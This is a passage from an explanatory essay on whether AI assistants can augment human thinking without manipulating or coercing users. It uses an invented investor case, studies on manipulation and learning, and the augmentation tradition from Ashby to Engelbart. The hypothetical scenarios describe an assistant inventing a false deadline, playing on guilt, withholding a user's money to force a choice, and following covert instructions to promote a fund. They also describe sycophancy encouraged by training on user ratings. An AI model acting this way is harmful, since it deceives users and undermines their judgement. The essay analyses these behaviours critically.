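# Can AI augment human thinking without coercing or manipulating the user?

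## The question and the terms it needs

Intelligence augmentation means using computers to make people better at thinking, rather than building machines that think for them. The idea took shape in the 1950s and 1960s. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) described the aim as raising a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and find solutions. For most of the time since, the tools for doing this were ones like word processors and spreadsheets, which give no advice on what the user should do. The obvious candidate today is the assistant, a conversational AI system that people use for advice, explanation or writing. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to generate text from a very large body of it. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, had over 800 million weekly users, according to a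 2025 figure cited in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

An assistant can answer a question about money or medicine with a recommendation and an argument for it, and the user may leave with a different opinion. This makes it harder to judge whether assistants augment thinking. We have to find out separately whether users end up understanding more and whether the assistant influenced them legitimately, meaning without manipulation or coercion.

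### Mara and the two funds

Mara keeps her savings in a fund that grows slowly and rarely falls. She has read about another fund, which has returned far more over ten years but lost a third of its value in one of those years. She asks an AI assistant whether to move her money. The conversation could go at least four ways.

The assistant might explain risk to Mara by going through how far the fund fell, how long it took to recover, what would happen if she needed the cash during a slump, and why a high past return doesn't guarantee a future one. She then makes up her own mind. When a colleague offers her a share in a property scheme the next spring, she knows what to ask about it.

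Or the assistant might just tell Mara to move 40% and leave the rest. The advice is honest and may well be good. She follows it, and in the spring she has to ask again.

Or it might falsely tell Mara that the risky fund closes to new investors at midnight, so she moves the money at eleven.

Finally, suppose Mara has given the assistant control of her account so it can pay her bills. It now refuses to release any of her money unless she agrees to the switch.

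Mara is invented, but her choice closely follows an experiment in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants across three subject areas. In the finance task, people divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a stable fund and a riskier one with higher possible returns. Some then chatted with a model covertly instructed to promote one of the funds, while others read cards that favoured one fund. Everyone then divided the money again and could stake a small bonus on the result. The researchers also counted uses of eight tactics, including false urgency, the tactic behind Mara's midnight deadline, but they did so in conversations about public policy.

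### Names for what happens to her

In this report, augmentation means help that leaves a person better able to understand and solve problems. The assistant augments Mara's thinking when it explains risk so that she can judge the next offer. When it tells her to move 40%, it does the task for her and leaves her no better equipped than before.

It isn't always wrong for an AI to do a task for someone. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who loses the skill of steering by the stars but gains satellite positioning. The navigator still knows where the ship is and can take it where they want. On their account, losing a skill disempowers a person only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. It is less clear whether judging an investment is such a skill, and the answer probably depends on who will be advising Mara in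 ten years.

Now suppose the assistant thinks Mara should switch and argues for it, showing her the fund's record, its fees and its worst year. This is rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind by giving reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the attempt succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny.

The midnight deadline, by contrast, is manipulation, which is influence that works by bypassing or corrupting a person's reasoning. The deadline corrupts Mara's reasoning with a false premise and bypasses it by leaving her no time to check. It is also deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation, so manipulation doesn't always involve deception. For example, the assistant could work on Mara's guilt by repeatedly reminding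 her that her sister's savings have doubled and that her children will notice the difference, even if everything it said were true.

Coercion is influence that removes a person's acceptable alternatives, typically by a threat. The assistant that holds back Mara's money leaves her reasoning intact; she may see that the risky fund is a bad idea and agree anyway because the rent is due. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz making the same distinction. He says that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A threat can be worded like an offer, as in "Agree, and you can have your money". Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines an offer as a proposal to make someone better off if they comply and a threat as a proposal to make them worse off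 if they don't, so the difference depends on the situation used for comparison. Mara was entitled to her money before the assistant proposed anything. Compared with having that money, refusing leaves her worse off, so the proposal is a threat.

Nudging means changing how options are arranged without taking any of them away. In the standard examples, which come from outside computing, a surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, or a cafeteria manager puts the salads at eye level. An assistant could tell Mara that the risky fund rose in nine years out of ten or that it fell in one, and the two sentences might well leave her in different moods. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. Part of the difficulty is that the assistant can't avoid arranging the options, since it has to mention one of the funds first.

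Steering means systematically pushing the user towards one belief or choice, whether or not the push is manipulative. An assistant that argues for the risky fund with every customer is steering, even if each of its arguments is sound. Researchers can detect steering without first agreeing on whether it is wrong. They can put Mara's question to the assistant a thousand times, in different words and from different imaginary customers, and count how often it favours each fund.

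On most accounts, manipulation damages, among other things, a person's epistemic agency, which is their capacity to decide for themselves what to ask, what counts as evidence and what to believe. The invented deadline reduces Mara's epistemic agency because it makes her stop asking questions sooner than she would have chosen to. An honest instruction to move 40% doesn't reduce it, although she makes little use of that capacity that evening.

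Three more terms concern measurement. A manipulative cue is a recognisable tactic in a reply, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. An assistant's propensity is how often it uses such cues, which Akbulut and colleagues compute as the share of replies that contain at least one. Efficacy is how far an interaction changes what people believe or do, compared with a control group. Propensity and efficacy can differ, since an assistant could nag in every reply without influencing anyone, or influence nearly everyone with a single well-placed falsehood. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure *persuasive* efficacy because a participant who switches funds after the chat may have responded to a good argument in it.

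One check is reflective endorsement, which is a person's continued acceptance of a changed belief or choice after learning how the change came about. Suppose Mara learns the next day that the midnight deadline was fake. She might leave the money where it is, or she might want it back. Her reaction is informative but fallible evidence, since she may forgive the trick more easily if the fund has gone up in the meantime.

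### Better output, better understanding, legitimate influence

In the version where the assistant tells Mara to move 40%, she may finish with a better portfolio than she would have built after an hour of explanation. Her output would then have improved without any change in her understanding, meaning what she can explain, apply and check for herself.

Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, make the same distinction in education. Performance is what learners do during a task with whatever support they have, while learning lasts and can be applied to new problems without help. A student who crams the night before an exam can perform well and retain almost nothing. Yan and colleagues complain that research on AI often confuses the two. They cite a meta-analysis of 69 studies that was meant to investigate "student learning"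 but reported a large gain in "academic performance" (a Hedges' g of 0.7, measured in standard deviations). They think the figure probably reflects success on the immediate task. In another study they cite, undergraduates gave their classmates better feedback with an AI tool, but the improvement shrank once they no longer had it.

The relevant measure is therefore unassisted transfer, which is how well people do on new but similar problems without the assistant. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) measured this with board games. Participants solved an end-game puzzle in Connect Four (139 people) or Othello (111 people) with an assistant's help, then tried related puzzles without it. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move at every turn, so its answers varied far more in form than in quality. Participants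 did better on the later puzzles when the assistant had explained the state of the board (a correlation of +0.23) and worse when it had supplied the next move (−0.24). This difference looks much like the one between Mara's explanation and her 40%. Both correlations are modest, and Li and colleagues say that they are associations, not effects, since people who prefer explanations may also try harder at puzzles.

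Help from an assistant also doesn't have to leave the user worse off. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of generative AI's effects on individuals and organisations, includes a study in which ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gain was still there a week later, and it was larger for students who had asked for explanations than for those who had the AI write for them.

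None of this determines whether the influence was legitimate, as Mara's case shows. If she asks the assistant what to do and it honestly tells her to move 40%, the influence is legitimate but teaches her nothing. Suppose instead that it gives her an excellent lesson on risk, then falsely adds that the fund closes at midnight. She will judge the property scheme better in the spring, but the assistant has still manipulated her. It could also coerce her into learning by locking her account until she passes a course on investment, and she might then understand risk better than most people do.

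Legitimacy also doesn't depend on how the investment turns out. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it subverts a person's deliberation. It does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting belief or choice is bad for the person. If Mara invested in the risky fund because of a false deadline and the fund doubled, she suffered only process harm. That harm may matter less in law than in philosophy. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

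### How developers make an assistant

Developers first train a large language model on a vast amount of text, then tune it to behave as an assistant. Part of the tuning draws on written rules. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, publishes such a document, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* states that the company's models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Developers can use such documents to generate artificial training examples. The other part of the tuning draws on people's ratings. In a common method described by Sharma and colleagues, developers train a second system, the preference model, to predict which replies people will rate highly. They then use its predictions as a reward signal, adjusting the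 assistant towards replies that score well.

The ratings can encourage sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy. They also tend to reflect what people like in the short term. If Mara rates a reply about her savings, she will most likely do so within a minute, years before she could know whether the advice was good.

### Three answers and four disputes

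People have answered this question in three ways. Followers of Engelbart hold that a tool can extend thought and leave the user in charge, if the machine supplies the means and the user makes the judgements. Others accept that an assistant will change its user's mind, and hold that it may do so by giving reasons the user can inspect and reject. Sceptics reply that help always steers people, because any answer selects and arranges what the user will think about next.

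These camps disagree on four points. The first is what makes an influence manipulative or coercive, and nudges are the hardest case for the definitions. The second is whether users understand more after the help is gone. The third is whether assistants manipulate people in practice, and whether the manipulation works. The fourth is whether users prefer help that weakens their judgement, and whether training on those preferences rewards it.

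## The case that a tool can extend thought and leave the user in charge

People have long used tally marks, maps and written numerals to think with, and nobody thinks a pencil manipulates its user. In the augmentation tradition, a computer is a much more powerful tool of the same kind, and its user still directs it. The founding texts, published between 1956 and 1962, all argue that machines could greatly increase what people achieve by thinking, but they leave very different amounts of the work to the person.

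### Ashby's amplifier

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) pointed out in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* that when a job needed great strength, the Romans could only look for stronger slaves. Real progress came when people learned to control natural sources of power, and a workman whose muscles produce about a tenth of a horsepower can now use a thousand. Ashby thought people were repeating the Roman mistake when they responded to a social or economic crisis by looking for a Napoleon. Intelligence tests had found few people with IQs above 150 and none above 200. If a machine could amplify intelligence as much as engines amplify muscle, its user could bring an IQ of a million to the problem.

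Ashby treated problem-solving as selection, or picking the right answer from all the possible ones, and set aside the question of what intelligence is. Producing possible answers is easy. A child who doodles symbols for long enough will eventually write a true equation in trigonometry, but will write false ones just as readily. With some mathematical training, the child writes fewer equations and gets more of them right.

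Ashby argued that a machine can do better than its designer, even though it selects only what it was built to select, because selection can happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve picks out the stones. In another example, Ashby knows two plumbers and decides to ring one of them, which is one bit of selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits (2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000). They have selected the same plumber, but she did far more selecting, and his small choice set it off. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* gives a similar example from chess. A computer can't play better than its programmers if they list every good move in advance, but it can if they program it to compare more moves than they could and to remember which ones worked.

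Ashby imagined using such a machine on a whole society. People would name the conditions they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a family income of at least £500 a year. Engineers would couple the machine to the economy and build it to keep making random changes there until all those conditions held. A small device called the Homeostat already worked on this principle. It returned four needles to their central positions by trying settings from a random list of about 300,000, and its designer hadn't foreseen which ones would work.

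The people who use this machine are in charge in the sense that it works only toward the conditions they chose. But Ashby said that once the designer has coupled the machine to the economy, the rest happens automatically. Nobody needs to understand the solution, and people may not like it, since a permanent curfew might satisfy the condition about crime. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a news story about Ashby's idea, compared the machine to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power. The comparison is too generous, because a bulldozer driver keeps steering. Ashby's machine is more like the assistant that tells Mara to move 40% of her savings. It may solve the problem, but it leaves people no better able to solve the next one.

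### Licklider's division of labour

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted a person and a computer to work on a problem together from beginning to end. His evidence that this would help came from the spring and summer of 1957, when he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and then saw at a glance what they meant. To compare six experiments on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech, he spent several hours converting the figures, because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, and then a few seconds reading off what he wanted to know. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what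 to work on according to how much clerical labour it would take.

Licklider admitted that one man's notes on himself make a weak study, but they explain the division of labour he had in mind. People would set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare events that no program covered. The computer would search, calculate, plot, run simulations and turn hypotheses into models that it could test against data. It could make elementary evaluations of a course of action where there were enough data for a formal analysis, but it would have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what was relevant.

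Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve them. He quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said that the question is not what the answer is but what the question is. Computers at the time needed a program that covered every case in advance, which was no use to someone who didn't yet know what to ask. Licklider wanted a machine that would help with trial and error by exposing flaws in the user's reasoning or unexpected turns in the solution. Such a machine would influence what its user thinks, and he likened using it to working with a colleague whose skills complement your own.

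Licklider divided the work between people and computers according to their strengths. People were flexible but slow, while computers were fast and accurate but rigid. He expected this division to change, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He was willing to concede that machines would one day do most thinking better than people. A study group working for the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military significance before 1980. By that estimate, there were perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

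An assistant can now do much of what Licklider reserved for people. It can propose hypotheses, suggest criteria, weigh options and recall relevant old papers, though it sometimes invents them. Users can still keep to his division of labour, but they now have to choose it, because the machine's limits no longer force it on them. Licklider left judgment to people because they were better at it. If the assistant becomes better than Mara at judging her investments, that reason no longer supports her continuing to do it herself.

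### Engelbart's whole system

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, described in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force, what would count as increasing a person's intellectual capability. The person might understand a problem faster or better, or understand one that used to be too complex for them. They might also find solutions faster, find better ones, or solve problems that had seemed insoluble. He had in mind the whole working lives of diplomats, lawyers, scientists and designers, not "isolated clever tricks".

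This list mixes understanding with output. Read literally, it would count Mara as augmented when the assistant tells her to move 40%, because she gets a better solution sooner. Engelbart's main illustration suggests that he wanted more. In it, an architect designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". The architect places an excavation in a steep hillside, specifies the floors and walls, looks at the result from the road above and moves the structure about five feet. He asks whether sunlight off the windows could blind a driver, and the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He also builds up linked lists of specifications and considerations, which Engelbart says represent the maturing thought behind the design. A client or another architect can later explore these lists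 and add notes. The clerk does an enormous amount of work, but the architect decides what to ask and how to act on the answers.

Engelbart gave the name "augmentation means" to everything that extends a person's basic abilities, and sorted it into four classes:

- artifacts, meaning physical objects, including those for handling symbols;
- language, meaning the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols attached to them;
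- methodology, meaning the procedures and strategies a person uses to work towards a goal;
- training, which brings the person's skill with the other three to the point where they are useful.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart described what he called the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. A computer is only one part of this system, and adding one changes the value of the rest. For example, Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy passages from old drafts into a new one, as word processors now do. At first it would just save typing. But a writer who can easily rearrange a draft can write down thoughts in any order and sort them afterwards, and can keep track of a more complicated argument while doing so. Files of reusable notes then become worth keeping, which makes more elaborate ways of working practical.

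Engelbart held that the resulting capability belongs to the whole system. He argued for this by asking where the intelligence is in a computer that does something impressive. A programmer can break the job down into statements in a programming language, then into machine commands. Engineers can continue down through storage units, logic circuits and transistors to the physics of particles. None of these layers contains the intelligence, which comes from the way they are organised. He thought the same was true of a brain made of nerve cells, and of a person working with tools. Someone who can write a complicated memo only by sketching, listing and redrafting has a capability that neither they nor the paper has alone. (Some philosophers later defended a stronger claim, known as the extended mind, on which a notebook can literally be part of someone's mind.)

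Engelbart's colleagues joked that he was after Ashby's "intelligence amplifier". He at first rejected the term because he did not plan to increase people's innate intelligence, but he later accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belonged to the system.

If Engelbart was right, it is harder to interpret why people do worse after losing a tool. A mathematician also does worse without pencil and paper, and nobody concludes that the pencil damaged her ability. But Engelbart counted training as part of the system too, so a person who stops practising can weaken the system even if the computer improves. Experiments on learning can show how often this happens with AI assistants.

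Engelbart also assumed that the key decision in solving a complex problem comes from the person's "mental structure", the way their concepts and images are organised at that moment. The basic purpose of the system's work up to that point is to develop that structure far enough for the person to make the decision. This rules out Ashby's automatic solver. It also gives Mara a reason to have risk explained to her even if the assistant could choose the better fund by itself, because on Engelbart's account the explanation is what the system is supposed to produce.

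### The brick and the pencil

Engelbart thought tools could also change the kinds of thoughts people can have. He built on the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who had argued that the structure of a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart added that how individuals handle symbols outside their heads affects the development of both a culture's language and its capacity for effective intellectual work. He called this the neo-Whorfian hypothesis. If it is true, tools affect thought directly, by making some mental operations easier, and indirectly, by changing the language people think in.

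Engelbart described four stages in the development of human thinking. In the first, people think with concepts they haven't put into words, as when someone lets a door swing shut and suddenly pictures the person behind them carrying coffee and pastries. In the second, they use symbols in their heads, so a shepherd can remember the number 27 instead of what each of 27 sheep looks like. In the third, they put symbols on sand or paper, where they can see and rearrange them. In the fourth, which Engelbart hoped to bring about, a computer stores, moves and transforms the symbols under the person's direction. He thought this would lead to concepts that nobody could yet imagine, just as people without writing could not have predicted long division or the bar graph.

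Testing the effects of a better tool is hard before anyone has built it, so Engelbart made an existing tool worse by tying a pencil to a brick. The sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization" took 7 seconds to type and 20 seconds to write by hand. With the brick attached, writing it took 65 seconds, or 42 seconds in larger letters. Writing it twice with the brick tired the hand and arm.

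Attaching a brick to the pencil made handwriting about three times slower at normal size. The timings don't show that it changed anyone's thoughts, and they come from an informal demonstration in which nobody practised with the brick for long. Engelbart then asked what a civilisation would be like if the brick-pencil were the best writing tool it could make. He thought commerce and government would probably keep records in a very different form, and society would develop differently. Long calculations and careful arguments would take so much effort that fewer people would try out new ideas. He claimed only that this thought experiment gave the hypothesis some intuitive support.

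He also considered the counterargument that if people need a concept often enough, their language will adapt to express it. He replied that English had changed far less since Shakespeare than the lives of its speakers had, so it was unlikely to be the best possible language for thinking about their problems. This is suggestive at most, since people can express many new ideas by adding words to an old language.

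When Engelbart reworked the report as a book chapter in 1963, he left out the brick but kept another thought experiment. He imagined that almost everyone carried a cheap device that could find a paragraph-long definition in under three seconds, and asked how vocabulary, schooling and people's willingness to explore unfamiliar subjects would change. Phones can now do this, but his questions haven't been settled.

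The neo-Whorfian hypothesis is the most ambitious part of the case for augmentation, because it implies that tools can give people new ways of thinking as well as faster work. It also makes it harder to argue that the user stays in charge. If the means of handling symbols affect how people think, then so do the engineers who design those means, which is why some critics say that tools remake their users.

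### The bicycle for the mind

Steve Jobs, a co-founder of Apple, called the computer a bicycle for the mind, which became the tradition's best-known image. In the 1990 documentary *Memory & Imagination*, he recalled a study that ranked species by how much energy they used to travel a kilometre. He said the condor used the least and humans were about a third of the way down the list. Then someone at *Scientific American* thought to include a human on a bicycle, who easily beat the condor.

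The comparison comes from *Bicycle Technology*, an article by the engineer S. S. Wilson in the March 1973 issue of *Scientific American*. Wilson added a cyclist to figures for animals and machines that Vance Tucker of Duke University had compiled. A person walking uses about 0.75 calories per gram of body weight per kilometre, more than a horse, a salmon or a jet transport. A cyclist uses about 0.15, a fifth as much, and travels three or four times as fast. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, that means about 10 kilocalories per kilometre instead of about 50. The cyclist was the most efficient of all the animals and machines compared.

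The bicycle comparison is attractive because a bicycle makes its rider much more capable without taking over. The rider supplies the effort, steers, and can get off at any time, and the bicycle has no destination of its own. Not all of these properties carry over to software, and they carry over least well to AI assistants.

| | Spreadsheet | Search engine | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user supplies the effort | Builds the model; the program does the arithmetic | Writes the query, then reads and compares the results | Anything from most of the work to a single question |
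| The user steers | Yes, within the grid | Chooses the query but not the ranking | Chooses the question, but often not the considerations or the conclusion |
| The user can get off | Yes | Yes | Usually, unless it controls something they need |
| The machine has no goal | Yes | Its operator may profit from certain clicks | Its developer trains it towards replies people like, and its operator may add instructions |

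Even a spreadsheet fails a test that requires the user to supply all the effort. If Mara changes one interest rate and 300 cells update, the spreadsheet has done the arithmetic, whereas a cyclist pedals the whole way. Mara still decides which quantities matter and how they depend on one another. Anyone who defends the bicycle metaphor therefore has to mean this kind of effort, and accept that a machine may do the rest. Licklider would have been happy with that. With an assistant, though, Mara can also skip the modelling by asking which fund to buy.

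Some people have updated the metaphor by comparing AI to an e-bike. On many e-bikes the motor helps only while the rider pedals, so the rider still has to work but travels further for the same effort. An assistant could work this way if it asked Mara for her own view before giving advice, or checked her reasoning and left the choice to her. Ordinarily it answers whether or not she has thought about the question, which makes it more like an e-bike with a throttle. The comparison concerns only effort, because the rider does all the steering on both kinds of e-bike.

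Steering is the more serious problem. When Mara asks about the risky fund, the assistant chooses which facts to mention, and she can't see the ones it left out the way a drifting cyclist can see the kerb coming. A search engine also influences her through the order of its results, but it shows her several sources that may disagree, and she has to put the answer together herself. The assistant usually gives her one answer with the disagreements already resolved. A good assistant will give her the other side if she asks, but she has to suspect there is one before she would think to ask.

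Mara can close the assistant whenever she likes, except in the version of her story in which it controls her bank account. In a more demanding sense, she is free to stop using it only if she can manage without it. Whether she can still judge an investment on her own depends on what she learned while using the assistant, and on whether she could do it before.

Philosophers disagree about whether an assistant can have goals of its own, but the bicycle metaphor has a problem either way. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the model had covert instructions to promote one of the funds, so participants who treated it as a neutral tool were wrong. A closer comparison would be a bicycle with a hidden motor that pulled gently towards certain shops. Training on people's ratings can also push an assistant's replies in a direction that none of its users chose.

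The bicycle comparison thus fits a spreadsheet well and a search engine fairly well. People can also use an assistant like a bicycle, but nothing about a conversation ensures that they will.

### New operations instead of answers

If conversation is the problem, one solution is to build AI into other tools. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen made this case in 2017 in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, an essay in the online journal *Distill*. They wanted AI to give people new operations to think with, as written numerals did, and called this cognitive transformation. They objected to the common picture of AI as an oracle that people consult for answers, which they called cognitive outsourcing.

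One of their examples is a tool for designing typefaces. It uses a generative model, a program that learns from many examples how to produce new ones, which in this case had learned from more than 50,000 fonts. The model represents each font as a list of 40 numbers, and slightly different numbers produce a slightly different font. To make a control for boldness, Carter and Nielsen took the average list for the bold fonts and subtracted the average list for the fonts that weren't bold. This gives a direction in which fonts become bolder:

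new font = old font + *a* × (average bold font − average non-bold font)

The user moves a slider to set the amount *a*, and the model redraws the whole alphabet. When the user makes a font bolder, the slider tends to keep the hole open in letters such as "e", as a skilled type designer would, although nobody programmed that rule. A program that only thickened every line would soon fill the hole in. The same method works for other qualities, such as slant and width, and users can combine them.

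With the sliders, a designer tries a change, sees how it affects every letter and decides whether to go further, whereas an oracle would take an order for a friendly, legible font and deliver one. Carter and Nielsen hoped that people would absorb such operations and begin to think in terms of them even away from the screen. This is close to Engelbart's neo-Whorfian hypothesis, with a trained model in place of the pencil. Licklider asked for something similar, a computer that turned static equations into moving models so that people could examine how they behaved.

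The tool does better than an assistant on most of the bicycle's properties. The designer steers, has to keep looking and judging, and isn't given arguments for any particular font. But the model learned what "bold" means from existing fonts, so conventional designs are easy to reach and strange ones are hard. Carter and Nielsen recognised this and discussed whether such interfaces might inhibit creativity. They demonstrated working interfaces but didn't test whether designers think differently after using them.

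Typefaces are also a favourable case because a designer can see at once whether a letter looks right. Mara would have to wait ten years to see how her investment turned out. An assistant could still make her a similar tool, such as a chart of her savings with sliders for how far the risky fund falls, how long it takes to recover and when she needs the money. She could move the sliders and find out for herself that a two-year slump is harmless if she can wait and disastrous if she needs a deposit for a flat next spring. She could then ask how long she could leave her money in the property scheme, without needing a chart. The assistant would still have chosen the sliders, and if it left out fees she might not think of them. But she would have an operation she could use again, which she doesn't get from being told to move 40%.

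### The part that matters

Everyone in this tradition lets the machine do some of the thinking, so they need to say which part the user must keep. Ashby left the user only the choice of goal. That is too little, because a person can choose a goal without understanding how the machine reached it. But requiring people to do all the thinking themselves would be excessive. Long division was once a serious part of working out an investment, and Mara loses little by leaving it to a spreadsheet.

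Licklider and Engelbart suggest a better test of whether the user is in charge. The user should decide what the question is and what would count as a good answer, and should understand the problem well enough to judge the answer. Mara doesn't need to be able to do the calculations, but she should be able to explain why she moved 40% and not 60%, say what news would make her change it back, and notice if the assistant had misread the fund's fees. If she can do none of these things, she has only approved a decision that the assistant made.

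Licklider and Engelbart wrote about machines whose users had to frame the problem and evaluate the result themselves. Their founding texts therefore can't show that people will keep doing both when an assistant offers to do them instead. Defending the same position today requires evidence that they do, and that they still notice when a fluent answer is wrong.

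## The case that an assistant may influence its user if it gives reasons

Suppose Mara asks a friend who works in finance about the two funds. He thinks she should switch. He shows her the fees and the worst year and answers her objections, and after an hour she agrees with him. He set out to change her mind, but hardly anyone would think he had wronged her.

Some philosophers and AI developers hold that an assistant may do the same. They accept that it will affect what its users believe, and they judge it by how it does so. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

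1. It isn't wrong in itself to change someone's mind. Teachers, doctors and friends do it all the time.
2. It is legitimate to change someone's mind by giving reasons they can examine and reject, because their own judgement then decides the matter.
3. An assistant can give reasons of this kind.
4. A reason doesn't become illegitimate because a machine offers it.
5. So an assistant may change its user's mind by giving such reasons.

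Few people dispute the argument's starting point, but the argument depends more on what it means to "examine" a reason. Mara can look up a fund's fees in two minutes, but if the assistant tells her that small companies recover faster from recessions, she has no quick way to check. The argument also concludes only that the influence is legitimate, not that she understands more afterwards.

### Otto's notebook

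One could argue more boldly that the assistant is part of Mara's mind, since Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that objects outside the head can be part of a mind. If that were right, the assistant's contributions would be her own thinking, and nobody else would be influencing her. There would then be no need to argue that the assistant may influence her if it gives reasons.

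Clark and Chalmers started with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers argued that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen.

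They then made the same argument about beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They also imagine a twin of Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The two men's bodies and brains are identical, but they have different beliefs and walk to different streets.

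Four things make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook. He can easily get at its contents, and he automatically accepts what he reads there. He also wrote each entry because he had consciously accepted it at the time. Clark and Chalmers thought that the first three were crucial and the fourth was arguable. They didn't require perfect reliability, since someone could steal Otto's notebook, but Inga's memory could also fail if she drank too much.

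### A notebook that argues back

An assistant can easily meet the first two conditions for someone who keeps it on their phone and asks it about every purchase. It usually fails the past acceptance condition, because it writes sentences that its user has never seen. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a partial exception, Digital Andy, a chatbot that draws on an outside store of philosophical texts when it answers. An assistant that answered Mara from notes she had written and checked herself would be much more like Otto's notebook.

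An assistant that can argue back could still be part of the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers saw no reason in principle why other people couldn't be part of someone's mind, given enough trust, reliance and access. They thought a secretary or an accountant might play this role. They also mentioned the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife Nell's good memory for them in crowded hotel lobbies. Nell could presumably have disagreed with him.

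Automatic acceptance is the harder condition to meet. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, whereas people ought to check what a language model tells them. Someone who uses a model well is therefore consulting it rather than extending their mind with it. This is a problem for anyone who defends an assistant's influence on the grounds both that it is part of the user's mind and that the user can examine its reasons. Mara could make the assistant part of her mind only by accepting its answers without checking them, and then she would no longer be examining its reasons.

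The same paper instead uses the term "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019 for systems that extend a person's abilities without requiring the person to accept their output automatically. Unlike a notebook, an extender adapts to its user and has abilities of its own. The user may therefore come to depend on the extender or lose the ability it extends, and someone else may use it to manipulate the user.

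Andy Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is part of human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we think about the dangers and benefits of AI. One of his examples is Go. After programs began to beat the best professionals, human players made more novel moves, and they weren't only copying the programs. Players seem to have learned from the programs that centuries of received wisdom had left parts of the game unexplored. Clark also wants people to become better at judging when to trust such systems, whereas Otto never has to ask himself whether to trust his notebook.

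Generative AI can also affect what a person is trying to do. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for thinking that falls between creating something under one's own direction and using outside resources to extend one's thinking. Suppose Mara starts an email to her bank and the assistant completes her sentence with a request to close the account. She reads it, decides this is what she wanted, and sends it. Otto's notebook contains directions to the museum, but it doesn't prompt him to go there.

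The notebook also stays as Otto left it, whereas the company behind an assistant can replace the model overnight. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many objected that they had lost something that mattered to them, and critics took their objections as evidence of unhealthy dependence.

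People notice when a model disappears, but they may not notice a quiet adjustment that makes the assistant more likely to recommend risky funds. Such a change would be like someone rewriting Otto's notebook while he slept. The assistant would be as easy to reach as before, and Mara would keep trusting it because of the old version's record. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe entries that someone had tampered with, and declined to give a general answer. But they suggested that, on their view, interfering with someone's environment may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. The extended mind thesis therefore doesn't excuse an assistant's influence, because if the assistant were part of Mara's mind, its developer could alter her mind without asking her.

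### What an adviser has to show

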